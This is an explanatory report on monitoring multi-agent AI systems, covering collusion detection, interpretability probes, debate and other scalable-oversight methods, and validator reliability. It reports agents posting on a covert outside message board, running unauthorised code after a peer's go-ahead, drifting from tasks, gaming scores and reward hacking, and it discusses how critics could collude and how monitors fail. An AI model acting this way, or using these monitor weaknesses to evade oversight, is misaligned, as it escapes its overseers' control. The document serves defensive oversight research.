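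A second group of agents communicated entirely outside the company's systems. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The outside researchers who found the posts believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The agents were doing a timed web search task and were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Most of the posts were on an old German-language wiki that had otherwise received about 20 edits in ten years. The researchers could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had. OpenAI's records, however, would have shown the board only as visits to an obscure site. A validator can look for many agents visiting the same site for no reason connected with their tasks.

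### How groups fail, and the signs they leave

Groups of agents can fail in at least four ways besides the feedback loop in the kitchen shop, and each leaves a different trace in the records.

| Failure | What happens | What a validator can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Agents secretly work together towards an outcome the owner would reject | Choices that match more closely than the evidence explains; channels nobody set up |
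| Spreading false claim | Agents repeat a claim until it seems established | The same claim in many transcripts, all leading back to one source |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each agent assumes that another has checked | A consequential action with no check in any linked transcript |
| Collective drift | The group's aim moves away from the assigned tasks | Many agents leaving their tasks in the same direction |

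The Hugging Face incident includes a false claim of this kind. The agents believed that the software scoring their tasks would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They had good reason to believe this, because the published version of the test includes such a check, but OpenAI's version did not. The agents warned one another on the board about the check, and many kept working for days to satisfy it, although they already had the answer that would have earned them the score. A validator that counted the agents who believed the claim would have found it well supported. Tracing the mentions back would have led to one paper and its code, and somebody at OpenAI could have said at once that they didn't apply.

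Diffusion of responsibility is harder to find because the problem is a missing check. Suppose the shop's customer agent promises a large discount because it assumes the pricing agent will refuse if the price is too low. The pricing agent grants it because it assumes the customer agent has asked the owner. Each agent's reason looks sensible in its own transcript, so a validator has to read both to see that nobody checked. It can list the checks each agent relied on and search the linked transcripts for evidence that they happened.

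OpenAI describes a related incident in July, in which an agent was going to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused after recognising that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. In a transcript, an approval from a peer with no authority to give it looks much like a real one, so the validator also needs information about who may approve what.

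Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might help the group. One agent wrote that its task had originally been an exploit challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A validator can look for this collective drift by comparing each agent's recent actions with its original assignment. A single agent that is off its task may be confused, but if 100 agents leave different tasks for the same new one within a day, they probably influenced one another. But the owner may have reassigned them, so the validator needs to see legitimate changes of plan.

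### Measuring whether agents act as a group

Agents sometimes coordinate without sending messages, by responding to one another's actions. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes ways to detect this from the actions alone. They rely on mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B.

Suppose two buying agents each place a large or a small order every day, with equal probability and independently of each other. The supplier's price rises the next day if the two orders differ and not otherwise. One agent's order gives no information about the next day's price, but the two orders together give one bit, enough to determine whether it rises. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. Riedl's first measure of synergy is how well two agents' current choices together predict their next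 ones, beyond what either choice predicts alone. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

The second measure compares the whole group with its members:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)],

where V is a figure for the whole group, such as total orders, and Xₖ is the choice of agent k. A positive S means that the group's total predicts its own future better than the members' separate contributions can account for.

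This second measure would miss an obvious form of collusion. Suppose ten sellers always raise and lower their prices together, and today's price level fully predicts whether tomorrow's will be high or low. The first term is one bit. But each seller's price alone also predicts tomorrow's level perfectly, so the formula subtracts ten bits and S is −9. Riedl notes that agents who duplicate one another can make the score negative. A third measure, based on how well any three agents together predict the group's future, avoids this problem and would give the ten sellers a high score.

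Riedl tested the measures on a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many are in the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they have to settle into different roles. Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with an invented persona for each agent, and personas plus advice to think about what the other agents might do.

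Taken together, the groups in every condition showed synergy that shuffled versions of the same records did not. But a company has to judge its own group, and the results for single groups were weak. On the second measure, only about 3.5 percent of groups passed the usual 5 percent significance test, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The third measure was clearly positive only when agents were advised to consider the others. That advice changed how the groups coordinated but did not significantly change how often they won, so a company that looked only at results would not have noticed the change.

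A high score does not mean that anything is wrong. In the same experiment, groups did best when their members both complemented and duplicated one another, as people in a good team do. An owner would have to learn each team's normal score and investigate changes. The evidence comes from a single game, and the first measure covers only pairs of agents, so it misses synergy among three or more. Real agents don't produce one number per round, so somebody has to choose what to count. That would be easy for the kettles, because orders and prices are already numbers. The measures don't require the agents' messages or access to the models.

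### Reading collusion from inside the models

Agents can hide colluding messages in ordinary text, so another approach reads the models' internal activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) run a probe on every agent and combine the scores to judge whether the group is colluding. Combining the scores is the hard part, because nobody knows in advance how many agents are colluding or which ones. A group of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible sets of two or more colluders, which is 1,013 for ten agents and more than a quadrillion for 50.

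One method finds the set of agents whose scores best fit collusion, then divides the likelihood of the scores if that set is colluding by their likelihood if everyone is honest. Another averages this ratio over all possible sets. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and a simple example shows why. It has 50 agents, and honest agents' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

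| Colluders | Total of all 50 scores | Highest single score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents that each score 4 | Rises by 8, as high as 1 honest group in 8 | 4, as high as 1 honest group in 630 |
| 25 agents whose scores each rise by 1 | Rises by 25, as high as 1 honest group in 5,000 | About 3, as high as 1 honest group in 14 |

An owner can use the highest score to detect a small, obvious conspiracy and the total to detect a large one with only faint signs. An owner who doesn't know which to expect can use both, but will get more false alarms.

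Rose and colleagues also describe how to test repeatedly without letting false alarms pile up. After each round, the monitor calculates how many times as likely the new scores are under collusion as under honesty, and multiplies a running product by this ratio. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. The chance that an honest group ever triggers an alarm is then at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. If every round's scores are twice as likely under collusion, the product passes the threshold of 100 (α = 1 percent) after seven rounds and the threshold of 10,000 (α = 0.01 percent) after 14. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how honest agents score, and it no longer holds if the monitor picks the best-fitting set of colluders each round.

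The researchers trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested the probes on other tasks. In one, blackjack players signalled to each other through their public behaviour. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with each of four open-weight models. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts after seeing a few examples of collusion from the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed. These cases matter most because the agents rarely say what they are doing. In one set of 229 collusive episodes, the agents mentioned their coordination in only two.

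Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that probes could have earned the near-perfect scores by detecting the instruction to collude, which every colluder and no honest agent had received in the earlier tests. To test this, they added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published type of probe could not tell these refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A second published method flagged 85 percent of the refusers and 88 percent of the colluders. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe with refusers among its examples, it separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the agents' context.

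Testing a monitor on the discussion after the committee has voted can also inflate its score. At that point, a rule that only checks for votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote. An owner who wants to prevent a bad decision needs the score from before the vote.

A probe that detects an instruction to collude still has some use. If nobody should be inviting the shop's agents to collude, an alarm alerts the owner that somebody has. But it doesn't show which agents accepted, so shutting down every flagged agent would also shut down those that refused.

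Mohsin and Rahman did find traces of the decision to collude. They gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join the collusion, and trained a probe on the choices. With the instruction removed, the probe distinguished joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. As a monitor, it caught 45 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate. If one group in 1,000 colludes, about 4 percent of such a monitor's alarms would be real. Monitoring the public discussion worked even less well. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued openly for the group's preferred option before the vote, and their best text-based method caught only 5 percent of attempts at the same false alarm rate. Their most encouraging result came from agents that had acquired the collusive goal through training, without any instruction to collude. Probes on these agents reached an AUROC of 0.995, although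 they may have picked up some other trace of the training.

These groups had three to eight agents and four rounds of discussion. Thresholds are also sensitive to changes in the setup. When Mohsin and Rahman reworded the prompts, their monitor's guaranteed limit on false alarms stopped holding until they corrected for the change. They also cite an experiment in which researchers warned the colluders that a probe was monitoring them. The probe ranked the agents almost the same as before, but it caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold. All these methods require the activations of every agent in the group, so a company whose agents run on another firm's closed model can't use them.

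### Finding the agent and the step responsible

Once a validator detects that a group of agents has failed, the owner needs to know where to intervene. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had annotators mark the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. They tested three automated methods for identifying both. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

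The models in that study included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and newer ones are probably better at it. Still, METR's investigators had far newer models in August 2026 and also found them unreliable at analysing long transcripts. Until attribution improves, it seems wise to treat the software's answer as a place to start reading, and to wait for a person's confirmation before restricting the agent it names. (A replay of the Hugging Face incident, which a later section covers, is another way to study such a failure.)

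In some group-level failures, no single agent is responsible. In the kettle loop, stopping either agent would have ended the losses, so each is equally a cause, and both followed their instructions. It would be more useful for the owner to ask which link in the loop is easiest to break than which step was decisive. Looking for the decisive step would lead the owner to correct just one order or one price.

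### What incentives can do when the owner can't watch

Economists have long studied employers who can't see how hard each employee works and so reward results instead. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) applies this approach to a team of AI agents whose designer, called the principal, can't directly observe what each one does. Each agent chooses the amount of resources, e, to put into its work, at a cost of ½·c·e², so doubling the resources quadruples the cost. The principal chooses the rewards and the number of agents.

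In the basic version, an outside system measures the agents' performance automatically. Ray proves that if conditions change, for example because the outcome becomes more uncertain, the best team size changes but the best rewards stay the same. In traditional models, the best rewards change. The results differ because Ray's principal can adjust the team size as well as the rewards.

Ray then replaces the automatic system with a supervisor, which is itself an AI agent. The more the supervisor puts into monitoring, the more accurately it learns how the team performed. But it has its own interests, so the principal has to reward it for monitoring, which adds a second incentive problem. The best rewards still don't vary with conditions.

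The result depends on agents responding to rewards as the theory predicts. Ray acknowledges that the main model treats the agents as identical and considers only monetary incentives, and leaves testing the findings in real applications to future research. A bonus has no obvious way to influence a language model. The rewards that shape its behaviour come mostly from training, which the kitchen shop's owner doesn't control. The owner does control team size, so advice to adjust it is at least practical, even if the proof doesn't apply to language models.

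The owner might have prevented the kettle loop by changing the agents' goals. More effort would not have helped, because both agents were already working hard at the goals they had. If the owner had told both agents to protect the shop's overall profit, and had let them see it, the pricing agent would have had a reason to stop cutting prices and the stock agent a reason to stop ordering. The owner would still need a validator, because agents can also cooperate to make a shared figure look good, as the agents in July tried to do with their test scores.

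Ray also finds that matching the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient. For a company with a limited budget, that means using its most capable validator on its most capable agents. But the company needs a validator good enough to judge those agents' work, and for the hardest tasks there may not be one.

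## Judging work that is too hard for the validator alone

Suppose one of the company's agents rewrites the software that handles payments. The change covers 4,096 lines in dozens of files, and the agent reports that the new version charges customers exactly as the old one did. The validator can follow any single function, but it can't follow the whole change well enough to tell whether the report is true.

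Most methods researchers have proposed for this situation use AI systems as capable as the agent to help the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers designed these methods mainly to produce feedback for training AI, but an owner can also use most of them to judge finished work.

### Four methods applied to one code change

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a second AI system reads the change and lists the faults it finds, and the judge checks only those. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a study in which people using AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than people without them. But a critic can be wrong, and the judge may not be able to tell.

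In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI system argue before the judge. One defends the change and the other attacks it, each can answer the other's points, and each is rewarded for winning. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large code change could proceed. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic then disputes one step, which relies on a library (ready-made code from elsewhere). The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number.

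The judge sees only one of the many lines of argument the two sides could have followed. If each challenge halves the part of the code in dispute, 12 challenges narrow 4,096 lines to one. This is why debate might let a judge settle questions far too big to work through directly. In the idealised theory, where both sides argue perfectly, a judge with little computing time can decide any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer took.

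Debate fails if lying is easier than exposing a lie. A dishonest defender might say in one line of argument that a function rounds amounts up, and in another that it rounds them down. A later version of debate adds cross-examination to prevent this. The critic can erase the defender's memory of the debate, ask it which way the function rounds, and hold it to the answer.

Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts with a person who splits the question into easier ones, such as whether the new version rounds correctly, whether it applies each discount once, and whether it can charge a customer twice after a lost connection. AI assistants answer these questions, and the person combines the answers into a verdict. Developers then train a model to produce such verdicts, and copies of that model become the assistants for harder questions. The judge sees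 answers instead of the code, and each round can handle harder questions than the last because the assistants have improved. The method breaks down when the question can't be split into parts that can be checked separately. If the fault appears only when rounding and discounts interact, every assistant may give a correct answer and the combined verdict may still be wrong, in which case the next round of training trains the model to repeat the mistake.

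Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, trains AI helpers to assist with judging. Developers start with tasks that people can rate unaided, such as writing tests or summarising what a file does. A person then uses the helpers' tests and summaries to rate the payment change, and these ratings help to train the next system. It is hard to know in advance, though, which simpler tasks will together be enough for judging the whole change. Because the person sees the code through the helpers' reports, a helper that has learned to please its raters may also mislead them with a clear summary that leaves out the flaw.

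Weak-to-strong training, from Collin Burns and colleagues in 2023, has a strong model judge the payment change in place of the weak judge. The weak judge first labels many smaller code changes as good or bad, with some mistakes, and developers train the strong model on those labels. Strong models sometimes become more accurate than the labels they learned from, perhaps because they already know a lot about working code and need the labels only to learn what the judge is asking for. But the strong model may instead learn to reproduce the judge's mistakes, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that no good theory explains how to guarantee the better outcome.

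The methods that are useful to the judge rely mostly on reasons that an AI system can put into words. A critic might suspect the payment code because it resembles thousands of faulty programs, but have nothing specific to show the judge.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest defender can also exploit the obfuscated arguments problem by breaking its case into so many difficult subclaims that nobody can tell which one is false. If one of 1,000 subclaims is false and the critic can challenge only one, a random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, even if the critic is certain that a flaw exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

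Another proposed form of debate uses a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its case into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate and claims that it is too high or too low. The two sides debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach something the judge can check. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins.

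Suppose the payment change has 1,000 functions, and the estimator's only evidence is that about one function in 1,000 in such code has a fault. It therefore gives each function a 99.9 percent chance of being correct. The prover can't expect to gain by disputing any of these figures unless it has more evidence about a particular function. But if faults are independent, the chance that all 1,000 functions are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the judge should not approve the change. To win, the prover needs better evidence, such as tests. If tests raised the figure for each function to 99.99 percent, the chance for the whole change would be about 90 percent.

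Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. However, some correct arguments lose. An honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win only if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The bare list of 1,000 functions is unstable, since changing each estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point moves the total from 37 to 90 percent. For a gate in front of payment software, rejecting some good work is safer than approving bad work. But the theorem shows only that winning strategies exist, and training might not find them. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

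### What happens when people and models judge real debates

In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Those results are weak evidence about the payment change, where the judge can open every file but can't follow them all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a closer case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could read in full. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer, an arrangement called consultancy.

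In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked less of the work itself when it could repeat the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. The pattern is tentative with only five pairings, but it suggests that before using debates, an owner should test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

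*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate clearly helped human judges. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single adviser made no significant difference. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6 percent is only a little better than guessing, though the study deliberately had about half the judges start with a mistaken belief. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was far from statistically significant.

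The results with AI judges matter more for an automated validator, and they were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Groups of human judges reached 65.3 percent accuracy with weighted voting, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges. When the AI judges in a panel were all alike, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

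Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used a tactic such as extra length, technical jargon, a logical fallacy or repeated appeals to its opening facts. Together, these tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so tactics chosen at random might do less. They never tested debates in which both sides used a tactic, so it is unclear whether the effects would cancel out.

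### Debate as training

An agent that learns from a validator's verdicts has an incentive to find the validator's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent it. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, it also read a short critique by a second copy of the model in training, and this copy received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

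Without the critic, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. Adding the critic kept the judge about as good at recognising correct solutions for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than this small difference in peak accuracy, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

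The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. But a fault in payment software that appears only when three files interact may be hard to explain in 150 words.

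### When a human reviewer trusts the agent too much

Human reviewers often know that the AI system they are checking is usually right, which tempts them to agree with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and an invented language, along with an AI assistant whose answers were correct 75 percent of the time. After talking with the assistant, people were right 71 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. These arguments improved accuracy on questions the assistant got wrong, but not significantly overall.

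In a second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The group that also received an AI-written list of points to check scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for the group without the list. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The assistants were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model might write a better list, but it would probably also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

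Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues' trial, in which people with an unreliable assistant outperformed the assistant alone. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. Some of them may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, even if the person never notices a mistake, but the advantage shrinks as models come to know everything the person knows.

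A reviewer at the company is even more tempted to agree, because someone who approves every action is right 99.99 percent of the time but catches no errors. An owner should therefore judge a reviewer, or any of these methods, by the results on cases where the agent was wrong. It may also help reviewers to read the critic's objections before the agent's assurance that everything works.

### How far a chain of overseers can reach

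If an agent is too strong for a weak judge to check directly, a company might use a chain of increasingly strong models. In this approach, called nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. Once approved, the stronger model helps check the next, and so on up to the agent that rewrote the payment software. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

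They treat each check as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system that tries to defeat oversight, which they call Houdini. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, and the chance that the Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind it wins once in 11 games, or 9.1 percent, and if it is 400 points ahead it wins 90.9 percent.

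Every model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, and levels off when there is nothing left to improve. This pattern fitted a simple counting game fairly well. They then used it to study four games that resemble oversight.

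| Game | How it works | Effect of higher general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and the Guard picks one | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to identify and vote out one secret killer (Houdini) | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini hides a harmful function in a program, and the Guard looks for one | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
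| Wargames | An AI system (Houdini) tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor (Guard) tries to stop it | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate's apparent lead is weak evidence of how good the method is, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. The judge's win rate of 51.7 percent is barely above chance.

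Backdoor Code is the closest to the payment change. Stronger Houdinis did better only because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at hiding them. That is mildly reassuring, but the backdoors were often obvious to people, and the programs came from coding competitions, whereas real sabotage could be spread over many files.

The percentages are also old extrapolations. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, on models from Llama 3.2 3B up to a version of GPT-4o. These models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so a gap of 400 is larger than any they tested. The figures aren't suitable as estimates for the models of late 2026.

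The formula for the chain is more useful. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. If g is the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, D is the final Houdini's rating in the game minus the first Guard's, and n is the number of equal steps, then the chance that every step succeeds is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − g + g/n)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

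If g = 400 and D = 0, the final Houdini is much more capable in general than the first Guard, but only as strong in this game. The game therefore gives a Guard a 400-point lead over a Houdini of the same general ability.

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 47.9% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

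Adding a step makes every check easier, but it also adds another check that can fail. Even with very small steps, no check succeeds more than 90.9 percent of the time, so a long chain will do badly. In this example, two steps are best. If the game doesn't favour Guards (D = 400), one step succeeds 9.1 percent of the time and two steps only 5.8 percent. Splitting the gap therefore helps only when Guards have an advantage over systems of similar ability.

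The calculation assumes the steps are independent. If a flawed model passes an early check and then helps to approve its successor, the later steps are less reliable than the formula implies. Even with a 57.7 percent chance of success each time, a company that repeated the process with each new generation of models would have a 33 percent chance of succeeding in both of the first two generations, and a 19 percent chance in all of the first three.

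### Training a cheap validator on costly verdicts

Even a method that worked perfectly would cost too much to use on every action. If a debate with a human judge costs $20, checking all 60,000 actions an hour would cost $1.2 million an hour. The company could instead hold debates about 60 actions, or 0.1 percent, and use the verdicts to train a small model that judges the rest for one cent each. This would cost about $1,800 an hour, with $1,200 for the debates and about $600 for the small model. If a single critique costing $8 gave verdicts that were nearly as good, the same $1,200 would pay for 150 critiques.

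Amodei and colleagues similarly suggested in 2016 that learning from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones might be a strong first step towards scalable oversight. Developers already train chat assistants this way. People rate a sample of answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant trains on the predictions.

If the 60 debates an hour were about randomly sampled actions, they would include an unacceptable action only about once a week, so the small model would learn very little about misconduct. The company could instead hold debates about actions that its existing validator has flagged. If that validator had the 90 percent recall and 1 percent false alarm rate of earlier examples, about 13 debates a day would be about unacceptable actions. Some debates should still be about random actions, to include misconduct that the existing validator misses.

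The small model may also be much worse on unfamiliar work. Suppose it catches 90 percent of unacceptable actions of the kinds it was trained on, and 30 percent of other kinds. If one unacceptable action in ten is unfamiliar, overall recall is 84 percent. If the company gives its agents new tools and half of unacceptable actions are then unfamiliar, recall drops to 60 percent.

Comparing the small model's verdicts with the debates wouldn't reveal this decline, because with a 1 percent false alarm rate, the two would agree on 99.0 percent of random actions both before and after the drop. To measure recall, the owner would need a collection of unacceptable actions, and finding even 20 by randomly sampling 60 actions an hour would take more than four months.

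A better test is to leave one kind of work out of the training. The owner could train the small model on everything except payments, then measure its recall on payment actions that the debates have found to be unacceptable. If recall is far lower than on familiar work, the model will probably also miss many unacceptable actions in the next new kind of work. After introducing a new tool or agent, the owner could also send the most unfamiliar actions to debate, but only until the small model has learned the new work, because sending 1 percent of all actions would cost $12,000 an hour.

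Small judges also have known weaknesses. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting wrong answers accounted for 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by the three best small models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much harmless padding swayed different judges. The score was 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for much stronger ones. Passing cases on to larger models may not correct these errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when a cheap judge was confidently wrong, three larger models together gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases.

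Training the agents on the small model's verdicts would make these problems worse. Kenton and colleagues found that the weaker the judge, the faster the model learned to exploit it, although an extra round of debate could make up for this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that using a monitor in training may teach an AI system to hide bad behaviour rather than avoid it. An owner who wants the small model to remain a reliable check should keep its verdicts out of the agents' training.

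### Could the debaters side with each other?

A company would probably use the same model for its critics as for its agents, since a weaker one might miss the flaw. If that model has hidden aims, the critic may share them. It could let a backdoor through by raising a trivial objection to the payment change and losing the debate, which would look normal to the judge. Engels and colleagues accept that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge, but their study doesn't address this.

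Defenders of debate reply that the two sides have opposing incentives. In the training by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour the solution, its author receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the debaters can't make a deal that leaves both with more reward. Kenton and colleagues also found that accuracy improved in training even when the instructions told the model to misbehave. But an instruction is easier to override than an aim the model has acquired, and opposing rewards may not matter to debaters who care more about the backdoor than about reward.

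An owner can make collusion harder by choosing a critic from a different developer and giving it no contact with the agents. The owner may give up less ability this way than one would expect. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the important factor was the critic's advantage over the judge in recognising wrong answers. An older, more trusted model might have that advantage even if it couldn't have written the payment software.

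Using several critics can also help, because only one of them has to report the flaw. If five critics each stay silent half the time, independently of one another, all five stay silent in about 3 percent of cases. But five copies of one model may all make the same choice, and then all five stay silent in 50 percent of cases. The owner can also slip code with known flaws into the debates to see whether the critics report them, although this works only if the critics can't recognise the test.

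The other methods have the same weakness. In iterated amplification, an assistant that lies about one subquestion can change the verdict, so it makes sense to ask two unconnected assistants about anything important. The formula for a nested chain assumes that every Guard tries to win. A Guard that sides with the next model lets it through, and that model then helps approve its successors.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules can also do harm, by disclosing information they shouldn't in the transcript. For instance, a critic of the payment change might prove a real fault by quoting a customer's card details. The judge would be right to accept the argument, but anyone who can read the transcript would have the card number.

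## Testing the validator and keeping its errors independent

Five copies of one critic may all fail to report the same backdoor, and a shared validator creates a similar risk for every agent that depends on it. Suppose a fake notice on a supplier's website tells buyers to pay into a new bank account, and all 1,000 agents in the running example try to pay. If each agent has its own validator, and each validator independently misses 1 percent of bad payments, about 10 payments go through. With the same miss rate, one shared validator that always gives the same verdict on the same case lets through all 1,000 payments 1 percent of the time and none otherwise, so the average is still 10.

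Whether sharing a validator makes things worse depends on whether each miss adds to the damage. At $500 a payment, the average loss is $5,000 with either separate validators or a shared one. With separate validators, the company would lose more than $10,000 in fewer than one in 500 incidents. With a shared validator, it would lose $500,000 in one incident out of 100, which might put it out of business. But if the agents all tried to publish the customer database, a single miss would do all the damage. At least one of 1,000 separate validators would almost certainly miss an attempt, while a shared validator would stop every attempt 99 percent of the time.

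### Why a third validator may add almost nothing

An owner can send each action to three validators and stop it if any of them rejects it. If each validator misses 10 percent of unacceptable actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 percent of unacceptable actions. In the running example, about one unacceptable action would get through each week.

Common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw, can ruin this calculation. Suppose 30 percent of each validator's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a false document that fools every model trained on similar text. If q is each validator's miss rate, c the share of misses with a common cause and n the number of validators, the chance that all of them miss is about

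c·q + [(1 − c)·q]ⁿ.

For three validators this is 0.03 + 0.07³, or 3.03 percent, so an unacceptable action would get through every five and a half hours.

| Validators | All miss, no shared causes | All miss, 10% shared | All miss, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

If 30 percent of misses are shared, no number of validators can bring the joint miss rate below 3 percent. Two validators that share only 10 percent of their misses can get below that rate. Extra validators also add false alarms. If each has a 1 percent false alarm rate and they err independently, going from one to three raises false alarms from about 600 to 1,780 an hour. An owner with money for more checking should therefore probably make the second validator more different from the first before buying a third.

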